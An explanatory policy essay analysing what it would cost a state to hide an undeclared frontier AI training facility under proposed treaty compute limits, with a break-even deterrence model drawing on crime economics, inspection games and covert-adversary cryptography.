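# What it would cost a state to hide a frontier AI training facility, and whether that cost would deter it

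## Hidden training facilities and the rules they would evade

A hidden training facility is a site that holds enough artificial intelligence (AI) chips to break an agreed limit, and that its owner has not declared and tries to conceal. The idea comes from arms control. Several groups of researchers want governments to cap the training of the most capable AI systems by treaty, because they fear that such systems could do catastrophic harm. A cap is much less useful if a signatory can keep training such systems in secret. The difficulty of doing so depends first on the cap, and the proposals differ so much that a hidden facility could be a room with three servers or a plant with 100,000 chips.

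### What a training run takes

A current AI model consists of a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer processes a batch of text or other data, measures the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the next batch. A first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and post-training then adapts it. Frontier runs are the largest at any given time, and developers keep enlarging them because more computation has tended to produce more capable models.

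Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia, as 990 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which also matters in training, though Scher and colleagues' draft treats it as less important than speed.

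A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips. Each batch starts from the parameters produced by the last one, so the chips have to pool their results after each batch before any of them can start the next. This is why they usually sit close together, joined by very fast links. Training methods that need less bandwidth would loosen this constraint, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count them among the trends that make any limit harder to maintain.

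Nearly all the electricity the chips use ends up as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 10 megawatts (MW), in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. At the same ratio, 100,000 would draw about 100 MW. That is a large industrial load but not an unusual one, since single cryptocurrency mines in the United States reach 500 MW. The cooling plant that removes the heat is the main feature satellites can detect.

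The illustrative table below assumes that the chips run at half their rated speed, as in the cost estimates of Scher and colleagues, and that each H100-equivalent draws one kilowatt. Lower efficiency would make every time in the table proportionally longer.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
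| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

A state would need close to 100,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a thousand chips could exceed it in about five weeks.

### The limits on offer

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of models that existed before the agreement. This ceiling is lower because developers have already released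 the parameters of many powerful models. Those parameters cannot be recalled, so an agreement can at most stop people from building much further on them.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would remain legal under supervision, but how much supervision is unclear. The article requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, while its commentary describes reporting without approval.

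The draft would also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed this threshold. Governments would have 120 days to locate and register all clusters above the threshold, and would update the register every 90 days. The hardware rule matters more to a would-be cheat than the ban on training, because an undeclared cluster is a breach from the day the deadline passes, even if the chips are idle.

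The registration threshold supports the ban on large training runs. As the table shows, 16 chips would take four years to complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP, so anyone who stays below the threshold gains little by breaking the ban. The threshold is less effective for post-training. On the same assumptions, which are again illustrative, 16 chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in about five months, and a site of that size need not be declared. The draft does forbid owners to use unmonitored chips for prohibited training, but inspectors have less to check when the chips are not registered.

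Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. They justify the low limit by arguing that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so computation has to stand in for danger, and that the limit needs a margin for better methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. This is why their draft restricts research on training methods as well as chips.

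Other proposals apply only above much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. These are the MIRI draft and three plans from 2025: a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans also cap the speed of computing systems. The conversions of those caps into H100-equivalents are illustrative and assume the 16-bit speed given above.

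| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring of hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 100 |
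| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 100,000 H100-equivalents | about 1,000 |

Miotti's plan is considerably stricter in practice than Aguirre's, though their training bans alone look equally loose. A system running at Miotti's speed cap would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at Aguirre's cap would need eight months.

A higher limit permits more training, but it also makes violations larger and easier for inspectors to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit comes down, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, before tracking new chips or supervising declared ones. Their argument is a reason to doubt that the MIRI draft could be enforced, but it does not show that a looser limit would be safe. If training methods keep improving, the limits in the looser plans would have to come down as well.

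A government could cheat by building a hidden facility, or by running a forbidden job in a declared data centre and lying about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the problem of confirming that declared computing did what its owner claims from the problem of confirming that no undeclared computing exists. The paper considers computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Monitoring devices in known buildings help with the first problem but do little for the second, because inspectors can't attach them to chips they haven't found.

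### Why export controls are a different thing

American export controls are also meant to hold back frontier AI in China. They restrict who may buy advanced chips and, since November 2026, who may rent them, but they do not limit what a state may train on the chips it has. They are also the law of one country, whereas a treaty limit would be a promise made by each government. Smuggling Nvidia chips into a declared and inspected Chinese data centre would break American law without breaching the ban on large training runs. If China left a cluster of home-made chips off the register, it would break its treaty promise even though Washington might have no export to license.

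The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export controls during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security switched to reviewing licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November it tightened the rules on renting computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil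 and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. This also removed the export control on the parameters of advanced models.

The new American rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or about 47 times the MIRI registration threshold. Running at half their rated speed, 758 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a month. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the American threshold, need no special permission under the new rule, and still finish a training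 run that the MIRI draft would ban.

### What is in force in December 2026

All four training limits in the table are proposals, and the United States and China have agreed to much less. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." According to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a separate channel is for communicating about incidents. Neither purpose involves a limit on training.

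Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists shared practices for testing advanced models among the dialogue's aims. Afterwards, Bessent pointed to an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That rule covers only how AI is used, so a country could follow it and still train models of any size. Both leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

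Trump's own position makes a binding limit look distant. In his speech at the same summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, he rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI. Scher and colleagues had conceded a year earlier that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and build from there. A dialogue with an incident channel could be that start, but it could equally go no further.

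The question of hidden facilities therefore concerns a treaty that nobody has signed, but governments could prepare for one now. They would later have to declare or conceal any chips and sites they acquire before an agreement. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but worry that this will change as governments realize what advanced AI could mean for their power.

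### What the decision turns on

For a state that has signed a limit and is thinking of breaking it in secret, the decision comes down to five quantities.

- The cost premium is the extra money a hidden facility needs to deliver the same useful computation as an open one, as a share of the open facility's cost.
- The schedule penalty is the extra time it needs, in construction and in training, to reach the same result.
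- The probability of discovery is the chance that other states learn of the facility before it has produced what its owner wanted from it.
- The cost of discovery is what the state loses if they do, whether through sanctions, sabotage, an armed attack or the other side's departure from the agreement.
- The value of the hidden computing power is what the state gains from the computation beyond what it could have achieved within the limit.

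## Four views on what would stop a state from hiding a facility

Researchers disagree about which of these five quantities would determine whether a state tries to hide a facility. Some think a frontier facility is so large, or so expensive to disguise, that no government would try. Others expect a determined government to pay whatever concealment costs, in which case only the risk of discovery, or having too little to gain, could deter it. Most of these researchers were designing ways to verify or enforce limits on AI and considered a state's decision to cheat only in passing, so several hold parts of more than one view.

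### Too big to hide, or too costly to disguise

One view is that a frontier training facility would be hard to hide because of its size, and particularly its cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, publishes a public catalogue of the largest AI data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which presents the catalogue, says "It's hard to hide the massive chillers" that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating. Without spies or any right of inspection, Epoch compares satellite images with permits and hardware specifications, and says it can estimate a site's capacity within narrow margins. An intelligence agency could start from the same public material and add its own sources.

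Frontier facilities are also growing. Epoch AI estimated that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At an illustrative one kilowatt each, as assumed in the earlier table, they would draw 2.5 gigawatts, as much as five of the largest American cryptocurrency mines. A government that wanted to secretly match an unrestricted frontier would have to hide something on that scale.

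If a treaty held everyone else to 10^24 FLOP, however, a site far smaller than today's largest could put its owner well ahead. The argument from size therefore has to work for smaller sites too, and some people who are otherwise doubtful about detection support it for 100,000 chips in one place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call 100,000 H100s in a single data centre "a large and likely detectable quantity". (Aaron Scher is also the first author of the MIRI draft.) Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a site of that size would be difficult to conceal.

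Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) make the argument from cost most clearly in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, which examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed. They conclude that a rich state could, but only with heavy costs and delays, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. They call such a facility "strategically uneconomic" because it makes sense only for an owner who puts concealment ahead of cost and performance.

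That qualification makes the verdict a weaker deterrent, because a state that secretly breaks a treaty does put concealment first. According to Teague and colleagues, such a state can choose easier sites, which is a stronger reason to avoid the seabed.

### A determined state would pay

Those easier places are on land. Teague and colleagues think that an underground site would be much simpler to maintain than an underwater one, and that ordinary industrial buildings present "an even lower barrier" because their construction attracts much less attention than a large operation at sea. They accept that a site on land may be easier to detect once it is running, but think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea probably offsets this. They therefore regard a hidden underwater facility as uneconomic and one on land as within a state's reach, though they do not estimate the cost of either.

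Scher and Thiergart argue that size and cost might not stop a government, because it could use distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model and exchange results over the distances between them. Google trained its early Gemini models across more than one data centre, and researchers have since found ways to make the exchanges less frequent. A state could split a forbidden run that needed 100,000 H100s across 20 clusters of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of these clusters, "if they have the chips to begin with".

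Spreading the chips out makes training less efficient. Scher and Thiergart suppose, for the sake of argument, that the 20 clusters would cost 30% more than a single site, which they say is "well within the budget" of a state bent on cheating. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, 100,000 of them would cost about $3.1 billion, and a 30% premium would add about $0.9 billion. These figures exclude buildings, power and staff. Still, few governments that could find $3.1 billion for a project they thought vital would abandon it over another $0.9 billion.

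The weak point is distributed training. Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical for this purpose, but they admit they do not know how far the field will get. If the premium turned out to be 300%, or if the method failed for the largest models, a state that wanted to cheat would again have to hide one large site.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitors should track AI chips and not rely on finding secret data centres. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), were more hopeful that electricity use could reveal undeclared computing. Scher and Thiergart reply that a 6 MW cluster is too small to detect this way. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity, and chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need a quarter of the electricity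 after three years.

Searching buildings would also waste much of the inspectors' effort. More than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, and some of the sites run classified government networks that any state would be reluctant to open to foreigners. Chips, by contrast, come from a narrow supply chain, in which Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that monitors would need to watch. Scher and Thiergart would still have the construction of data centres monitored as a backup.

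Scher and Thiergart favour what amounts to a chip registry, a record of who holds each AI chip and where, kept from manufacture onward. This addresses the condition in their argument, because a state cannot fill 20 hidden buildings if monitors can account for every chip it owns. So although they doubt that monitors would find the buildings, they think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement, given strong political will and enough access.

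Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about detecting chips that already exist when an agreement begins. They conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner worked to conceal them. Their discussion of electricity also suggests that heavy industry could help hide a site. A power company would certainly notice the constant 10 MW load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and chemical plants also draw power steadily, so the size of the load would not identify the facility as an AI site. Chips inside an existing plant of this kind would add to a large load that already had an explanation.

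That argument covers only one of several clues. It leaves out where the chips came from and the engineers who would know what the plant contained. A government that could hide a facility might also choose not to. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would follow, but a government deciding whether to hide a facility would have to consider that response.

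### The danger of discovery deters

In cryptography, a covert adversary is a party that breaks the rules only while nobody can tell, a term Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell used in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Unlike an open attacker, who can fail many times and try again, a covert one has to escape every method of detection for as long as the project lasts, because a single failure ends the secret. On this view, a state will refrain from violating a treaty if the probability of discovery, multiplied by the harm discovery would cause it, exceeds what it expects to gain. Construction cost is secondary, since a government might accept spending an extra billion dollars and still fear what its rivals would do if they found out.

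On this view, monitors don't need a method that works every time. Wasil and colleagues concede in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that "No single method is foolproof", but they expect several methods together to cover one another's gaps. For illustration, five independent methods that each had a 20% chance of exposing a facility would together have a 67% chance. The true figure would be lower if the methods tended to miss the same facilities, as they might if a site were very small.

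Trying to hide a facility can also draw attention to it. Teague and colleagues observe that a state guarding a seabed facility might close off waters or restrict fishing, and that the more aggressively it did so, the more suspicion it would attract. Similarly, they note that a state that refused reasonable monitoring of its coast during negotiations would give the other states a reason to look harder.

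The other half of the argument concerns what would happen to a state if its facility were discovered. The best-known work on this is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They fear that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could upset the balance of power. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under it, a state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals".

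DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* summarises the proposed actions against a rival's project. States could spy on the project, launch cyberattacks against it, or strike its data centres and the infrastructure and supply chain behind them. They could also recruit or blackmail insiders to tamper with the model. If these threats are real, a state caught with a hidden facility could lose its chips and model as well as its reputation, possibly before it has gained anything. The threat does not depend on a treaty, because each rival would be acting in its own defence.

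This reasoning applies only partly to hidden facilities, for two reasons. First, it concerns bids for dominance, and rivals might not treat an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips as one, so a state could hope to stay below the level that provokes an attack. Second, rivals have to know about a facility before they can sabotage it. Teague and colleagues note in a footnote that this kind of deterrence depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power, with or without an international agreement. Severe consequences for being discovered therefore do little to deter a state if the probability of discovery is close to zero.

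Rivals would also have to be willing to act. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI?* describes a hopeful outcome in which rivals would stop any country that tried to develop superintelligence alone, so development would have to proceed on terms they at least tacitly accept. It notes that this depends on "how credible a deterrent sabotage is". Early evidence of a hidden facility would probably be ambiguous, such as an unexplained building or shipment. A government that accuses or attacks on such evidence may be wrong, as the United States and its allies were about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. A state that expects its rivals to hesitate will give less weight to the penalty.

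### Too small a share to matter

A state might hide a facility successfully and still gain little from it. AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, considers this possibility in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million.

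That cluster is five times the size of the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider, but it is a quarter of 1% of the world's total. The scenario treats computing power as a main driver of AI progress, because researchers use it both to train models and to test new methods. A project with such a small share would move slowly. The plan tries to keep it slow by steering declared development towards using more computing power rather than better training methods, because a hidden project could copy published methods but not the chips.

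The argument is strongest when declared computing is plentiful and in active use. In discussion after publication, one author acknowledged that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one if the world had dismantled its chip industry. A similar problem would arise under the MIRI draft even if the chips survive, because their owners could not use them for large training runs. Under the earlier table's assumptions, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents running for eight months would do a thousand times as much computation as the largest training run the draft allows, so the site's lead in training would be greater than its share of the world's chips suggests.

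Better methods could also undermine the argument. A reader who replied to AI Futures Project's announcement thought that researchers would probably find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system. A small share of the world's chips might then be enough. Another reader answered that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing, so a small project couldn't find or exploit most of it. The disagreement matters because better methods could make a hidden facility much more valuable without more chips.

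AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* leaves such questions open. It admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the future of AI and the best strategies for handling it, and invites others to study whether the plan is feasible.

### Where the views fit together

People disagree partly because they have different kinds of facility in mind. The chillers in Epoch AI's satellite images serve some of the largest computing sites in the world, while Scher and Thiergart's clusters hold 5,000 chips each. It is quite possible that the largest sites are impossible to hide and the small clusters are not. People still dispute whether a group of small clusters can do the work of one large site, and how much more that would cost.

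Monitoring could also deter a state without guaranteeing detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say that monitors cannot rule out a hidden site, which is a problem for a government that wants to be sure its partner is complying. But a partner thinking of cheating wants to be sure it will escape notice, and it may not be able to get that assurance either. A one-in-three chance of exposure would leave the monitors far from certain, but it could be enough to stop a state that expected to lose its facility and its treaty partners if caught.

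AI Futures Project relies on both the danger of discovery and the small gain from hiding a facility. The less a state expects to gain, the smaller the threat needed to deter it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the plan includes a threat called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted messages telling them to continue. If China detected an American breach, it could cut off most of the computing power the United States relied on.

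The hidden share is tiny only as long as the declared computers keep running. If the deal collapsed and each side disabled most of the other's machines, a surviving hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could be a large part of what was left. A state that expected a collapse might therefore value a hidden facility as a reserve.

Of the five quantities, the argument from size and disguise depends on a high cost premium and a high probability of discovery, since others will find a site that is too big to hide. The belief that a determined state would pay requires the premium to be small relative to the value of the hidden computing power, and the probability of discovery to be low. Deterrence depends on both the probability and the cost of discovery, because a very low figure for either can cancel a high figure for the other. The argument from small share depends on the value of the hidden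 computing power. None of the four views rests mainly on the schedule penalty, but it affects all of them, because a slower project costs more to run, gives rivals longer to find it, and may deliver its result too late to be worth much.

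## When hiding a facility pays

Four of the five quantities fit into a short inequality, which shows how large each would have to be to change a government's decision. The fifth, the schedule penalty, affects the decision by changing the others.

### The break-even rule

If an open facility costs K, a hidden one that delivers the same useful computation costs K(1 + m), where m is the cost premium. At m = 1, hiding the facility doubles its cost. The state pays this cost whether or not the facility stays secret.

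Let p be the probability that rivals discover the facility before it has done its job. If they do, the state gets none of V, the value of the hidden computing power, and suffers a further loss, L, from being discovered. Otherwise, the state gains V. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sets a similar deadline for monitors, who should detect a violation before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

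On average, hiding brings the state (1 − p)V − pL before it has paid for the facility. It therefore gains from hiding if

(1 − p)V − pL > K(1 + m).

Solving for V gives the break-even value, the smallest gain at which the project is worthwhile:

break-even V = [K(1 + m) + pL] / (1 − p).

The top line is the cost of the facility plus the expected penalty. Dividing by 1 − p raises the figure, because the state collects V only if the secret holds. The same inequality gives the premium that would just deter a state with a known V:

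m* = [(1 − p)V − pL] / K − 1.

If m* is negative, hiding doesn't pay even when concealment is free. Solving for the probability of discovery gives the level that monitors would need to reach:

p* = [V − K(1 + m)] / (V + L).

The rule assumes that the state acts as a single decision-maker, tries to hide a facility only once, salvages nothing if its rivals find the site, and can rely on the machines to work. It also leaves out what the rivals might be hiding themselves.

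### What an open facility costs

The earlier estimate of $3.1 billion for 100,000 H100-equivalents covered only the chips, at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $31,000 each. An open facility also needs servers, a fast network, a building, cooling and a power supply. If the servers and network bring the cost of the computing equipment to $5 billion, and the building, cooling and power supply add $2 billion ($20 million for each of the 100 MW the chips draw), K is about $7 billion. Only the chip price comes from a published source, and the other costs are round numbers assumed for illustration.

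Electricity would barely change the total. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW for a year costs about $70 million, or 1% of K.

### A worked example

Suppose, again for illustration, that hiding the facility doubles its cost (m = 1), that the state has an even chance of escaping discovery (p = 0.5), and that discovery would cost it $100 billion. The facility costs $14 billion and the expected penalty is $50 billion, for a total of $64 billion. Because the state has only an even chance of benefiting from the hidden computing power, that power must be worth twice the total, or $128 billion, for the state to break even.

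The table shows how the break-even value moves when the premium or the probability of discovery rises, with and without a penalty.

| Case | Break-even V if L is zero | Break-even V if L is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding doubles the cost, p = 0.5 | $28 billion | $128 billion |
| Hiding triples the cost, p = 0.5 | $42 billion | $142 billion |
| Hiding doubles the cost, p = 0.7 | $47 billion | $280 billion |

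Tripling the cost instead of doubling it adds $14 billion to the break-even value in both columns. That is a 50% increase if discovery carries no penalty, but only 11% if the penalty is $100 billion. The 11% increase is unlikely to change a government's decision, because the government could estimate V only roughly. Raising p to 0.7 more than doubles the break-even value in the second column, because the state becomes more likely to incur the penalty and less likely to get the gain.

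The premium therefore matters most when punishment is weak. At even odds of discovery, a $14 billion facility costs more than the expected penalty only if the penalty, L, is below $28 billion. A state that expected only a diplomatic protest would be in that position. Discovery would still matter to it, because the project would be worth nothing if rivals stopped it in time.

Now suppose the state values the hidden computing power at $500 billion. With the same odds and penalty, it would expect to gain $200 billion before paying for the facility, so it would build at any price below that. To deter it, the premium would have to be about 28 times the cost of an open facility. Scher and Thiergart supposed a premium of 30% for a project spread over 20 sites. With the premium still at 1, monitors could deter the state by raising p from 0.5 to about 0.81. If p stayed at 0.5, its rivals could deter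 it by raising the penalty above $472 billion.

The premium for hiding a facility, m, can deter a state by itself only if m is high and the value of the prize, V, is modest. If V were $50 billion and nobody punished violations, a premium of about 2.6 would be enough.

These results depend little on the estimate of K. If an open facility cost $10 billion, the break-even value in the first example would rise from $128 billion to $140 billion. Technical failure would matter more. If the project had a one-in-five chance of producing nothing useful even when it stayed secret, the break-even value would rise from $128 billion to $160 billion.

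A state can also pay a higher premium to make discovery less likely. Each percentage point cut from p is worth 1% of V + L to the state, or $6 billion in the $500 billion example. Tripling its costs instead of doubling them would therefore be worthwhile if the extra $7 billion cut p by more than about 1.2 points. A high premium may mean that the state has bought better concealment, which would make the more expensive facility more attractive to build.

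A violator can also choose how to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that it needs to get past only one part of a verification system, so a rational violator will pick the part least likely to catch it. The overall probability of detection is then roughly that of the weakest part. If lying about the use of a declared data centre were safer than building a hidden one, better searches for hidden sites would do little to discourage cheating. They add that the safest route may be so costly that a violator accepts more risk on another, so in the rule a violator compares routes by both p and m.

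### Punishment and the odds of being caught

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (the average benefit, weighted by the odds) exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders can have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. A state's alternative is whatever it could achieve within the treaty's limit, so V counts only the gain beyond that.

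In Becker's model, an offender keeps the proceeds even after a conviction, as would a state whose hidden facility had already delivered its results. If the state kept V in every case, the break-even value in the first example would fall from $128 billion to $64 billion, so half of the deterrence in that example comes from stopping the project in time. A real case would probably fall between these two figures, since a state whose facility was destroyed might still have a partly trained model and engineers who had learned a good deal.

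Losing the proceeds also changes Becker's best-known result. He showed that, for an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, a 10% rise in the probability of conviction deters exactly as much as a 10% rise in the punishment. People with experience of the courts generally thought that probability mattered more, and Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes in American states that usually found the same. He concluded that offenders must, on balance, like risk.

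A government need not be risk-seeking to be deterred more by a rise in the chance of detection, p, than by the same percentage rise in the penalty, L. A higher p makes the government more likely to lose V as well as to pay L. If V is $500 billion and L is $100 billion, a 1% rise in p, from 0.5 to 0.505, reduces the state's expected payoff by six times as much as a 1% rise in L.

Catching offenders requires police and courts, while threatening a heavier penalty may seem to cost little. In Becker's basic model, if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. Governments designing a treaty might likewise be tempted to threaten severe penalties and avoid the expense and intrusion of inspections.

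With m = 1, deterring a state that valued its hidden facility at $500 billion would take a penalty of more than $9 trillion if p were 5%, and more than $48 trillion if p were 1%. Few things short of a major war do that much damage. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Governments have even more reason not to impose such a penalty, because a nuclear-armed violator could retaliate against whoever punished it.

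### When inspectors and violators plan around each other

Becker's individual offender takes the odds of conviction as given. In arms control, inspectors choose where and when to look, expecting a violator to plan around them, and the violator knows this. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a model of an inspector who checks compliance with an obligation, such as a treaty, that the other party may want to break. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that makes compliance the other party's best choice.

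*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an example based on stores of spent nuclear fuel. A full stocktake at the end of each year reveals any theft. Inspectors can also make one visit during the year, after three, six or nine months. The operator gains a fixed amount for each quarter that a theft goes unnoticed and incurs a fixed sanction when it is discovered.

If the inspectors always came in June, the operator would steal just after they left. Their best plan is to choose the date at random, with a probability of one third for the first date, one half for the second and one sixth for the third. A theft at the start of the year, or after three or six months, goes unnoticed for five and a half months on average, so the operator can't gain by choosing among those times. It will obey the rules if the sanction exceeds about 1.8 times its gain from one undetected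 quarter. If the inspectors have only an even chance of detecting a theft that has already happened, the sanction has to be about 2.7 times that gain. If they never detect one, it has to be 4 times that gain, because the theft can go unnoticed until the stocktake.

Nuclear inspectors count the casks in a known store every year, so a theft can go undetected for at most a year. There is no equivalent stocktake for hidden AI facilities, so an undeclared building could go unnoticed for years. The closest substitute would be a complete chip registry, because an audit could show that chips were missing even if nobody had found the building that held them.

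*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified*, considers what happens when inspectors announce their strategy in advance and the other side believes them. Deterrence depends on that belief. A government decides using its own estimate of p, which may be well below the true value if its rivals keep their best detection methods secret. An informant the state didn't know about could expose a facility once it was built, but would not have deterred the state from building it. To deter a violator, monitors have to reveal enough of their capabilities to be believed, at the risk of helping the violator plan around them.

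### What a covert cheat will risk

Cryptographers have a precise way of describing this kind of deterrence. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, assumes that a covert adversary will weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit of cheating. The paper measures protection by a "deterrence factor", the minimum probability that honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat, though a cheater may still succeed.

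In their basic method for a joint computation, one party sends two encrypted versions of the program, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one version is rigged, the check has an even chance of exposing it. With ten versions, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten, but the method takes more computing. This chance of detection, called the deterrence factor, plays the same role as p in the break-even rule. In the worked example, a factor of one half would stop a state that valued a hidden facility at $100 billion, but not one that valued it at $500 billion.

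Aumann and Lindell define the factor as the chance of detection when a party cheats, because a party that behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can be caught at most once in 100 times, however good the checks are. For the same reason, ten years without a discovery under a treaty doesn't show how good its monitors are. They could be excellent, so that nobody dares to cheat, or poor, so that several states have cheated without being caught.

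The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks what deterrence would cost during a pause in AI development by two rival powers. The pause can hold only if each country's benefit from cooperating is at least as large as the cost of enough monitoring to discourage cheating. The monitoring needed increases over time because growing computing power could let a cheating country reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In his example, which rests on assumed payoffs, cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

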